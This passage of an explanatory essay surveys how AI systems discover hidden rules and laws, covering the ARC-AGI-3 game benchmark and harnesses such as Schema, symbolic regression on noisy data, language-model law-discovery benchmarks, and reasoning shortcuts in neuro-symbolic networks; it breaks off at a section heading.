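The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers built the games. They avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on basic notions, for example that objects persist, collide and rotate. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and kept the rest hidden.

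An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. The foundation divides the median tester's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result. If the median tester took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The official test stops the agent at five times the human figure. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game of six levels, an agent that completes the first two as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14%.

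ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so it isn't a typical person's score. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### Three ways to get the rules wrong

The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning, and found three common failures.

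The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus found by its fourth move that one key rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped the bucket in paint. It never combined the two to paint the pattern shown in the corner of the screen, and scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 played LS20, a game about matching a key to a goal, as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. It then used its moves to test ideas from Breakout.

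In the last kind of failure, a false theory works at first, much as the doubling rule fits the first five counts of regions in a circle. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level needed the real mechanic, which involves pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 more often named the right one but did not commit to it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

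### Writing the rules down as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. In this harness, a language model writes its theory of a game as a world model, a program that predicts what each action will do.

In LS20, for example, the player moves a piece towards a goal that opens only if the key, a figure in the lower left corner, matches the figure on the goal in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles rotate the key or change its shape or colour. With six shapes, four colours and four orientations, the key has 96 possible states.

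The language model first writes code that interprets the grid's 4,096 coloured cells as objects and variables. For LS20, these would include the piece's position and the three properties of the key. The model then writes rules for how the grid changes. The program must predict the next grid from the current grid, an action and a record of anything the grid doesn't show.

The harness tests the program by replaying every move so far and listing each one that the program gets wrong. Once the program fits, the model can use it to search for a sequence of actions that would win the level or set up an experiment, without making any moves in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time, compares each result with the prediction, and cancels the rest at the first mismatch.

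On level 3 of LS20, a tile appears that changes the key's colour. The program has no rule for the tile, so it predicts that the key will stay orange when the piece steps on the tile, but the key turns blue. The harness stops the plan and returns the mismatch to the language model, which can add a rule for the tile and replay the history to check that the new version still predicts the result of every earlier move.

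One move refuted the old rule but didn't determine the new one. "The tile turns the key blue" and "the tile moves the key on to the next colour" both fit what happened. Level 3 needs only one colour change, so a player can finish it with either rule, but level 4 needs three, which makes sense only under the second. Stepping on the tile again in level 3 would have shown which rule was right with a few extra moves.

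Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, replayed recordings of the game LS20 on the game's own code. In 9 of 18 human plays, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal. In at least the one play shown in detail, the first turn had already changed the key as needed. In the same situation, a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, mistook the white plus that turns the key for an item it had collected, then followed a seven-move route to the goal. The goal was expected to open under either theory of the white plus, so winning wasn't evidence for either one over the other. The model corrected itself later in the game.

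Aioanei and colleagues trained the model to check its theories more. It then checked far more often but completed fewer new levels in the same time. They also found that when the model had misread evidence it already had, advice to check didn't help, but a note stating the missed fact did.

They also found that a replay of one failed attempt can make a model look as if it lacked an idea that it would have found on another try. They went back to four points in failed plays and let the model continue from each one ten times without help. It finished the level in 19 of the 40 attempts.

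### How much the program helps

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the official setup, which gives them no tools. The table compares Schema with the models' coding agents, which are supplied by their developers and can keep notes and run code.

| Model | Developer's coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
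| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

These figures are cleaner than the 98.98% and 95.35% in the group's July announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. For the July figures, the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

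The researchers removed parts of the harness one at a time and tested each version on the ten hardest public games, using Opus 4.8. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the game in prose instead of code, to 62.3% without the replay test, and to 59.2% without the planning tools. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came when the agent kept following a plan after a failed prediction. On level 2 of LS20, for example, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 more actions after the first mismatch, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

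The public games are a weak test of how any harness will do on new ones. They are easier than the hidden games, and anyone can study them while designing a harness. To show this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses for three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

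Better evidence comes from DiG-bench, whose games use short strings of text and also hide their rules. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games, with and without Schema. Schema's advantage shrank as the model spent longer thinking. At medium effort, the model won 19 games with Schema and 11 without it, while at maximum effort it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it.

A strong model may not need to write a program. Kaiming He (2026), in *VISTA*, describes a harness built around an exact visual memory, which lets the model call up any earlier screen and rearrange what it looks at while it reasons. The harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 40.68% to 100%, and the model took 57.4% fewer actions than people did on their first try.

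Some help makes models play worse. Tufa Labs won the competition's first interim prize in June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the lab reported that hand-made tools made the model worse. When Aioanei and colleagues added a computed summary of the game to every turn, their model completed 41 to 43 levels per run instead of 45. As Sutton would have expected, the model did better when it could work out its own description of the game than when software written by people supplied one.

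### Astra and the hidden games

On the official test, a model can carry forward only the text of its replies from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. When OpenAI let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the older parts of long conversations, the model finished all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

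ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of score with GPT-6 Astra in September. The scores for later models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's results.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

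With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is hard to do by luck, since a player with a poor theory of the rules wastes moves. Running the model at that effort on the 55 hidden games used for the official scores cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

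In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 96.7% under OpenAI's settings with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from this that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. But OpenAI's settings don't supply the rules of any game. They let the model remember what it has tried, and a human player who forgot most of that between moves would also do badly.

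Marcus welcomed Astra's shorthand as evidence for symbols. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms, and another lists which cell to click for each operation. Most of the notes that ARC Prize prints record positions, controls and plans, not general laws of the game. They are good evidence that Astra tracks a game in symbols, but weaker evidence that it reasons by applying written rules, especially since its best scores came with reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

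Astra did write explicit rules when it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then a model of the moving patrols. It used a separate script to compare its predictions with what happened. Schema makes its models follow a similar routine.

The competition for open-source entries was harder, because each entry had to play 110 hidden games in nine hours on a single GPU without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, in results released on 4 December. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, so the agent keeps what it learns about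 a new game only in those files and its recent context. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

### Worlds where one move can refute a rule

These results are evidence that AI systems are not helpless when people haven't fixed the axioms first. Nobody gave Astra or Frieder's agent the rules of the hidden games, so they had to find them. Random play almost never wins a level after the first.

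Practice may explain part of the improvement. The foundation believes that leading models had trained, by accident or design, on material resembling the first two ARC sets. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number codes for colours without being given them. Practice on similar games could have helped the later models in the same way, though they would still have had to find the rules of each hidden game.

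The more serious objection is that rules are unusually easy to find in these games, which give the player advantages that a biologist doesn't have. ARC Prize says that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", so one wrong prediction is enough to refute a program. An experiment takes a few moves, and the player can reset the level after a bad one. The player also sees when a level is complete.

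The games also don't require new concepts. The designers built them from notions like rotation and collision, which appear many times in any large language model's training data. The difficulty is recognising which notions apply and how they combine. DreamCoder, by contrast, had to build vector addition itself before it could express the laws of physics. ARC Prize seems to agree, since Faisal reports that its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will have tasks that require new ideas.

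Scientists do work hard to make their laboratories resemble such games, by controlling conditions and repeating trials. Where they succeed, a method like Schema's might carry over with few changes. But some error always remains, and Schema's replay test allows for none. In one LS20 run, the program had to match 252 recorded moves. If each record had a 1% chance of being wrong, even a correct program would have matched all 252 only about 8% of the time. The harness would usually have reported a mismatch, and the language model would have tried to repair a theory that was already right.

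## Whether laws can be found in noisy measurements

Schema's replay test assumes the record has no errors, but even the true law's predictions will differ slightly from most laboratory measurements. A program that looks for laws in real data therefore needs a rule for how large a difference to accept.

Most such programs use symbolic regression, which searches for both the form of a formula and the constants that best fit the data. Ordinary regression starts from a formula such as y = a + bx and finds the best a and b. Symbolic regression also tries y = a + bx², y = a·sin(bx) and other combinations of the permitted operations, fits the constants in each, and keeps the formulas that score best.

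### Weighing fit against simplicity

Adding a term to a formula never makes its best fit worse, so a score based only on fit would always choose the longest formula. One common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion:

n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of parameters (constants fitted to the data). The lowest score is best. The first part falls as the errors shrink, while each extra parameter adds ln n.

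Adding a squared term to the straight line y = a + bx gives the curve y = a + bx + cx². If the squared term reduces RSS by a factor of 1.1, it lowers the curve's score by n·ln 1.1, but the third parameter raises the score by ln n.

| Measurements | Gain from the better fit | Penalty for the extra parameter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.0 | Line |
| 200 | 19.1 | 5.3 | Curve |

With 20 points, an improvement of this size could easily come from the curve fitting the errors. With 200, that is very unlikely.

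The choice matters most outside the measured range. Suppose the 200 measurements are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 10, with a typical error of 1 unit. Within that range the two fitted laws differ by at most about 0.7, less than the typical error of a single measurement, but they differ by about 9 at x = 20 and about 26 at x = 30. With only 20 measurements the line would be chosen, and if the curve is the true law, the line will be wrong by more than 20 at x = 30.

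The criterion also doesn't allow for the number of formulas tried. With 20 measurements, a program that tries a hundred useless terms will accept about ten by luck. Counting parameters doesn't always measure simplicity either. The formula y = sin(bx) has only one parameter, but with a large enough b it can pass close to almost any set of points with y-values between −1 and 1. Many programs therefore penalise the length of a formula as well.

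### From BACON to AI Feynman

Pat Langley and his colleagues wrote the BACON programs from the late 1970s on. The programs used a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, compute their product. If the result is nearly constant, report a law. We can apply these rules to a planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P, with both equal to 1 for the Earth:

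| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P, rise together, so we compute D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so we multiply it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so we multiply them to get D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

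The method works here because someone chose the right two quantities and astronomers have measured them very precisely. A 10% error in P would change the last column by about 20%, and if the tolerance were wide enough to allow for that, the method would also accept false laws.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a neural network to imitate the data and then tests the network for structure. For example, if shifting two positions by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, only the distance between them matters, so one variable can replace two. The program recovered all 100 equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Its designers had given it the relevant variables, their units, and data computed from the equations. It still recovered most of the equations when the data included noise of a ten-thousandth of the typical value,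 and almost half when the noise was a hundredth.

Laws about change over time are harder to find. Sparse regression searches a long list of terms for a few that together give a system's rate of change. According to *Supplementary Materials for MAAT* (2026), it recovers compact equations when researchers have complete records of every variable and accurate rates of change, which they rarely have. Noise damages the rates most. If we measure an object's position every tenth of a second with an error of 1 centimetre, the speed we calculate from two successive positions has an error of about 14 centimetres per second.

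### Adding axioms to the data

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many formulas may fit a small or noisy data set equally well, but few of them also agree with established theory. Two systems use agreement with theory to narrow the choice.

*AI Descartes* (2021) describes a system that finds candidate formulas by symbolic regression, then passes them to an automated theorem prover, which tries to show that they follow from or contradict axioms written by people. For Kepler's law, the axioms include Newton's law of gravity and the force needed to keep a planet on a circular path. Setting the two forces equal gives P² = 4π²D³/(GM), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. A candidate in which P² grows as D³ passes, but one in which it grows as D^2.98 fails, even if it fits the measurements slightly better.

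The system's designers also tested it on the slowing of moving clocks and on how gases stick to surfaces. According to relativity, a clock moving at speed v runs at √(1 − v²/c²) times its normal rate, where c is the speed of light. At the speed of a car, the difference between this formula and the simpler 1 − v²/2c² is too small for any clock to measure. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the first gives 0.44 and the second 0.60. Axioms can settle which formula is right when measurements of slow clocks can't, but only if the axioms themselves are right, since the theorem prover would have rejected Einstein's formula if given Newton's axioms.

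AI-Hilbert combines the two steps. People write the axioms as polynomial equations and inequalities, and the program looks for a polynomial law that fits the data and follows from the axioms, or comes close to doing so. It can also identify axioms that are inconsistent with the others, a small step towards revising a theory. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) tests the system on known laws, including Kepler's, using real measurements for two problems and simulated ones for the rest. The axioms for the first eight problems came from the AI-Descartes project, and those for the others were extracted by hand.

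These systems come closest to AlphaGeometry's division of labour, since one part proposes formulas and another deduces. But people supplied most of the axioms used in the deduction, so the systems are weak evidence that a program can find axioms. According to *ERBench* (2026), AI-Newton, from 2025, starts without a supplied theory and builds general laws from the results of particular experiments. So far it has been tested on Newtonian mechanics, where the laws are already known.

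### Language models as proposers

A language model can narrow the search for a formula by suggesting ones a scientist might think of. In a simple version described by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, researchers from MIT, Northeastern and Oxford show GPT-4o a plot of a function and ask for a formula with unknown constants a, b and c. An ordinary optimisation program then fits the constants to the data. In LLM-SR, a more elaborate system, the model writes formulas as Python functions, and the ones that fit best become the starting point for the next round.

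It is hard to tell whether a model has discovered a law or recalled it. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that on textbook equations the error often dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that the model had recognised the problem. The paper therefore introduces 239 problems that a model is less likely to have memorised. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable, for instance asking for the distance between two masses given the force. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemistry problem, the rate of a reaction might contain kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

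Each method could make up to 1,000 calls to a language model per problem. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini did best on the rearranged equations, finding the right formula for 31.5% of them. The same model found 7.2% without any data, so most of the successes depended on the measurements. A good fit was weak evidence that a formula was right. Another method, LaSR, predicted every test point to within 10% on half of the rearranged problems but found the right formula for only 6%. All the methods did worse outside the range of their data, though those that found more of the correct formulas tended to do better there.

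The models in that test were small and are now old. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger ones and let them choose their own experiments. It used 108 altered versions of 12 laws of physics. In one, for example, the exponent in the law of gravity is changed, so a model that recites Newton's formula will be wrong. Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the easiest setting for gravity, the model chooses the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. In the other two settings, the law is part of a larger system, and the model may see only how objects move or orbit, but it also receives the other equations it needs.

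| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 40.3% | 75.9% |

These results came from exact measurements. When Zheng and colleagues added noise of 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12 to 16%, and it kept falling as they raised the noise to 0.1. The numerical error of its formulas hardly changed, so the model was still finding formulas that fit the data, but fewer of them were correct.

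Noise that small should not hide a law. If the force falls to an eighth when the distance doubles, an error of one part in ten thousand might change the measured ratio from 0.125 to 0.12501, which still rules out an inverse-square law. Plausibly, the model relied on exact ratios and did not switch to a statistical test. That would be a fault in its method, which better models or tools may correct.

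Access to Python raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the code to refine an early guess instead of looking for alternatives, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, studied how such investigations go wrong. They examined 243 runs of a small Gemini model on NewtonBench. In 25% of runs the model made claims its own data did not support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. To reduce these errors, they built EpiCompass, software that records every hypothesis and retests it on all the experiments so far. The model generates four new candidates at a time, updates its confidence in each hypothesis, and must review the whole record before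 it submits an answer. With EpiCompass, the two error rates fell to 20% and 10%, and the NewtonBench score rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. A different model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, achieved the highest score in the study, 72.1%, up from 66.5% without the software.

The same study includes simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, where the model is given noisy paths of moving particles. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the error in the predicted paths to a tenth and raised the share of worlds solved within three attempts from 18% to 36%. But the score for explaining the physics in words fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51, so the software seems to have improved the model's predictions more than its understanding.

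### Laws from real data

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test on real data. It collects 118 problems in six disciplines from 381 scientific papers, with about 8 million data points. Each problem comes with its published formulas, and the models try to beat the best of these on data they have not seen. A score of 0.5 means that the new formula is as accurate as the best published one, and halving the error gives 0.75.

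GPT-6 had the highest average of the 14 models, at 0.51, about level with the published formulas. This is a considerable achievement, since scientists developed those formulas over years and the model had at most 30 rounds of interaction per attempt. To see how much came from memory, Huang and colleagues also asked all 14 models to write each published formula from a description of the variables alone. GPT-6 beat the published formula 59% of the time on the 46 problems where no model could do this, and 36% of the time on the 11 where every model could. Perhaps scientists have already refined the famous formulas so much that they are hard to improve.

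A formula that fits the data better is not necessarily a better law. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist. Huang and colleagues therefore scored each formula separately against scientific requirements from the papers. When two models submitted different formulas for the same problem, the one that fit better also met more of the requirements in only 54% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Language models did the grading, but they agreed with five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

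In another part of the study, the researchers knew the correct law because they had made it by adding a new term to a published formula. They fitted each new law to the real data and built a simulator that returned measurements with errors resembling the real ones. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of these problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall. This is the best evidence here that a program can find an unfamiliar law despite realistic noise. The ability is recent, since GPT-4o-mini found none of the complete laws. The new terms were often hard to detect. All 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light dims as it passes through a substance, but none found the added term.

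Some models found better formulas than they submitted. In the problems that Huang and colleagues analysed, the best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher on average than its final answer. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. The scores came from held-out data that the models could not see, so they had to choose a formula using the data they had, as scientists do.

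*EurekaBench* (2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and understanding in a comparison of seven AI agents with human scientists on problems such as how turbulence affects the power of a fusion reactor. The strongest agents matched or exceeded the scientists' predictive accuracy, but the agents' formulas scored much lower for the insights that could be drawn from them.

Programs without a language model have also recovered known equations from real measurements. Strey (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, tested a method on a simulated chaotic system and a real electrical circuit. The method feeds each prediction error back into the model, which keeps small errors from growing out of control. It recovered the correct form of the equations even when the noise in one measured variable was five times as large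 as the signal. The other variables must have carried enough information to compensate for that noise.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes another test. Their program AlexNot-ODE, which has no neural network, looks for the equations that compress a data set best, counting both the errors and the length of the equations. They report that it rediscovered differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from short, noisy series of real data. As with the electrical circuit, scientists already had these equations, so a person could recognise the right answer, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar equation is right.

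### What a good fit leaves open

A proof that passes Lean establishes the theorem, but the Bayesian information criterion only ranks the formulas tried, and one will come first even if all of them are wrong. The next measurement can also change the ranking, just as the curve ranked above the line only after the data grew from 20 points to 200.

A law may also look wrong because something is missing from the data. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's law predicted. Astronomers kept the law, assumed an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they looked for another hidden planet but never found one. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by changing the law. A program given only measurements of the two orbits could not have determined which remedy each case needed.

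Confounding is a related problem, in which a third factor affects both quantities we compare. Suppose doctors give sicker patients higher doses of a drug. Patients on higher doses may then die more often, and a formula fitted to their records would predict, perhaps wrongly, that smaller doses save lives. More records of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in that prediction. Most of the tests above avoid this problem because the model sets the inputs or receives a list of the relevant variables. Learning the variables from raw observations is a further difficulty.

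Sometimes several laws fit equally well however many measurements we take. Suppose a drug leaves the blood by two routes, through the kidneys at a rate r and through the liver at a rate s. Its concentration falls as e^(−(r+s)t), so we can learn only the sum r + s from blood samples. If the sum is 0.4 per hour, r = 0.1 with s = 0.3 fits as well as r = 0.2 with s = 0.2. But if the patient's kidneys fail, the concentration halves in 2.3 hours under the first law and 3.5 under the second. A urine test would distinguish the two laws, because it measures how much of the drug leaves through the kidneys.

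A law is identifiable if the available kind of data could determine it. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) presents a test that keeps one law fixed and changes only what the program can observe, so that the data determine the law in one version and provably cannot in the other. The paper reports no known earlier AI scientist that checks whether it is stuck because its proposals are poor or because the answer is not in the data. According to *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, one record of a system over time is almost always enough to determine a linear law in which every variable affects every other. It may not be enough if many of the variables don't affect one another, as is common in biology. Strey likewise warns that a perfect fit does not guarantee a unique law.

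### Choosing the next measurement

Optimists can reply that scientists can collect more data. In the example of the line and the curve, 200 measurements between 0 and 10 left the two laws almost indistinguishable by eye, but one measurement at x = 30 would separate them, since the predictions there differ by 26 units and the error is about 1. A program that can list the rival laws can calculate where they disagree most and measure there.

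Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, tried this on NewtonBench. A language model proposes up to five laws, and a program picks the next inputs from about 2,000 possibilities, favouring those where the proposals disagree. The model then writes its final law in a fresh conversation, which contains the measurements and any draft but not the earlier discussion. On problems of medium difficulty, with Python available, this method cut GPT-4.1's average number of measurements from 43.0 to 8.9 and raised its share of correct laws from 37.5% to 43.1%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average fell from 22.5 to 8.6 and the share of correct laws rose from 16.7% to 40.3%.

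But choosing inputs at random worked almost as well. GPT-4.1 found 11 of 24 laws with random inputs and 10 of 24 with either way of measuring disagreement. Most of the saving must have come from other parts of the procedure. Mandve and Fernando limited their program to four measurements at a time, while the ordinary agent could request long lists. The program also began by varying one input at a time and calculating the exponents automatically, which may have left little to determine with later measurements. Their simulator also returned exact values. Choosing inputs by disagreement should matter more when measurements are noisy, because two laws can't be told apart if their predictions differ by less than the error.

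A second approach, Bayesian experiment design, calculates which experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines it with a language model and scores the result by how well it predicts the results of experiments the program has not run. This scoring suits cases where the true law is unknown, because it doesn't require a correct formula to compare with.

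These methods help most where experiments are quick to run. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) limits the number of experiments a program may run, but each one is only a call to a simulator. A biologist may wait weeks for one result, and *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that symbolic regression often needs large data sets. *Data-Driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2025) attributes the method's successes in physics to clean data and well-defined laws, and says that biology poses different challenges.

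Some experiments are impossible or unethical. Astronomers can't move Mercury to see how its orbit changes, and doctors can't make a patient's kidneys fail to find out which law describes a drug. A program can look for a substitute, such as the urine test or patients whose kidneys have already failed. If there is none, the best it can do is list the laws that remain possible and the predictions on which they differ.

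## Whether learned symbols keep the meaning the rules assume

Most of the programs that looked for laws received tables whose columns people had already named, such as distance, period and force, whereas a self-driving car receives pixels. Its designers can write down the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", but a program can't apply the rule until something, usually a neural network, has found the pedestrians and red lights in the image.

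Researchers could train the network on images in which people have marked every pedestrian and every light, but this is expensive. So they often record only the correct action for each image, called its label, and use the rule to work backwards from an action such as "stop" to what the network should have seen. The network then has to learn the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" from the rule and the labels.

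### Training through a rule

Suppose each training example is a pair of images of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data doesn't specify which digit each image shows.

Take an image of a 1 followed by an image of a 0, with the label 1. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines logic, probability and neural networks, uses the pair as follows:

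1. The network looks at each image separately and estimates the probability that it shows a 1. Early in training these estimates are little better than guesses, say 0.6 for the first image and 0.3 for the second.
2. The program uses the rule to find the readings that would give the label 1, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
3. It adds up their probabilities. The reading (1, 0) has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and (0, 1) has 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the label has 0.54.
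4. Training changes the network's weights to push 0.54 towards 1. Raising the first estimate by 0.01 adds 0.004 to the total, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds 0.002. The network therefore moves towards (1, 0), the correct reading.

This gets around LeCun's objection to training through logic, because the probability of satisfying a rule changes smoothly.

Another method, semantic loss, computes the same sum but uses it only as a penalty while training a network that also predicts the label directly. The rule is not applied after training, so the network can break it. Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities. They multiply two degrees for "and", and for "or" they add them and subtract the product. In the example this gives 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.49, which is lower than 0.54 because the formula for "or" subtracts an overlap even though the two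 readings can't both be true.

### The flipped network

In the example, the first guesses happened to lean the right way. If the network had started with 0.4 and 0.7, the label would again have had probability 0.54, but training would have pushed the network towards (0, 1). It could end up reading every 1 as a 0 and every 0 as a 1. Here is how that network does on XOR, and on AND, whose answer is 1 only if both digits are 1:

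| True digits | Network reads | XOR: correct answer | XOR: network's answer | AND: correct answer | AND: network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets XOR right, because two digits differ exactly when their opposites differ. It gets AND wrong whenever the two digits are the same. More training data for XOR would not correct the swap, since the XOR table already covers every possible pair.

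*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full analysis of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rule and gives the right labels but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. The network that confused lego builders with people who enjoy lego was another example.

A self-driving car can make the same mistake if its network reports a red light whenever a pedestrian appears. The car still stops correctly, but its explanation for stopping is false. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians during emergencies. A proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would have the same problem, because it would rely on the network to identify pedestrians correctly.

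### Counting the shortcuts

We can count the shortcuts before training. In the XOR task, two pairs of digits have the label 0 and two have the label 1. A network that reads both images together could read each pair as itself or as the other pair with the same label and still give the right answer. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to read the four pairs, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

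If a single network reads each image separately, it has only four ways to read the digits 0 and 1: correctly, flipped, always as 0 or always as 1. The last two give every pair the same reading, so only the flip remains as a shortcut. With three digits and a label that says whether the number of 1s is odd, the flip also fails, because it turns three 0s into three 1s and so changes the number of 1s from even to odd.

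If M combinations of concepts share a label, there are Mᴹ ways to read them without changing the label. The total number of readings is the product of these numbers over all the labels. For adding two digits from 0 to 9, with the two images read together, the total is about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

These shortcuts also occur in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the three-digit version of XOR and on adding two digits, using every possible combination, until they had 30 near-perfect networks for each method. All the XOR networks learned a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of the addition networks, depending on the method. When the networks had to read each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

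### Right sums from wrong digits

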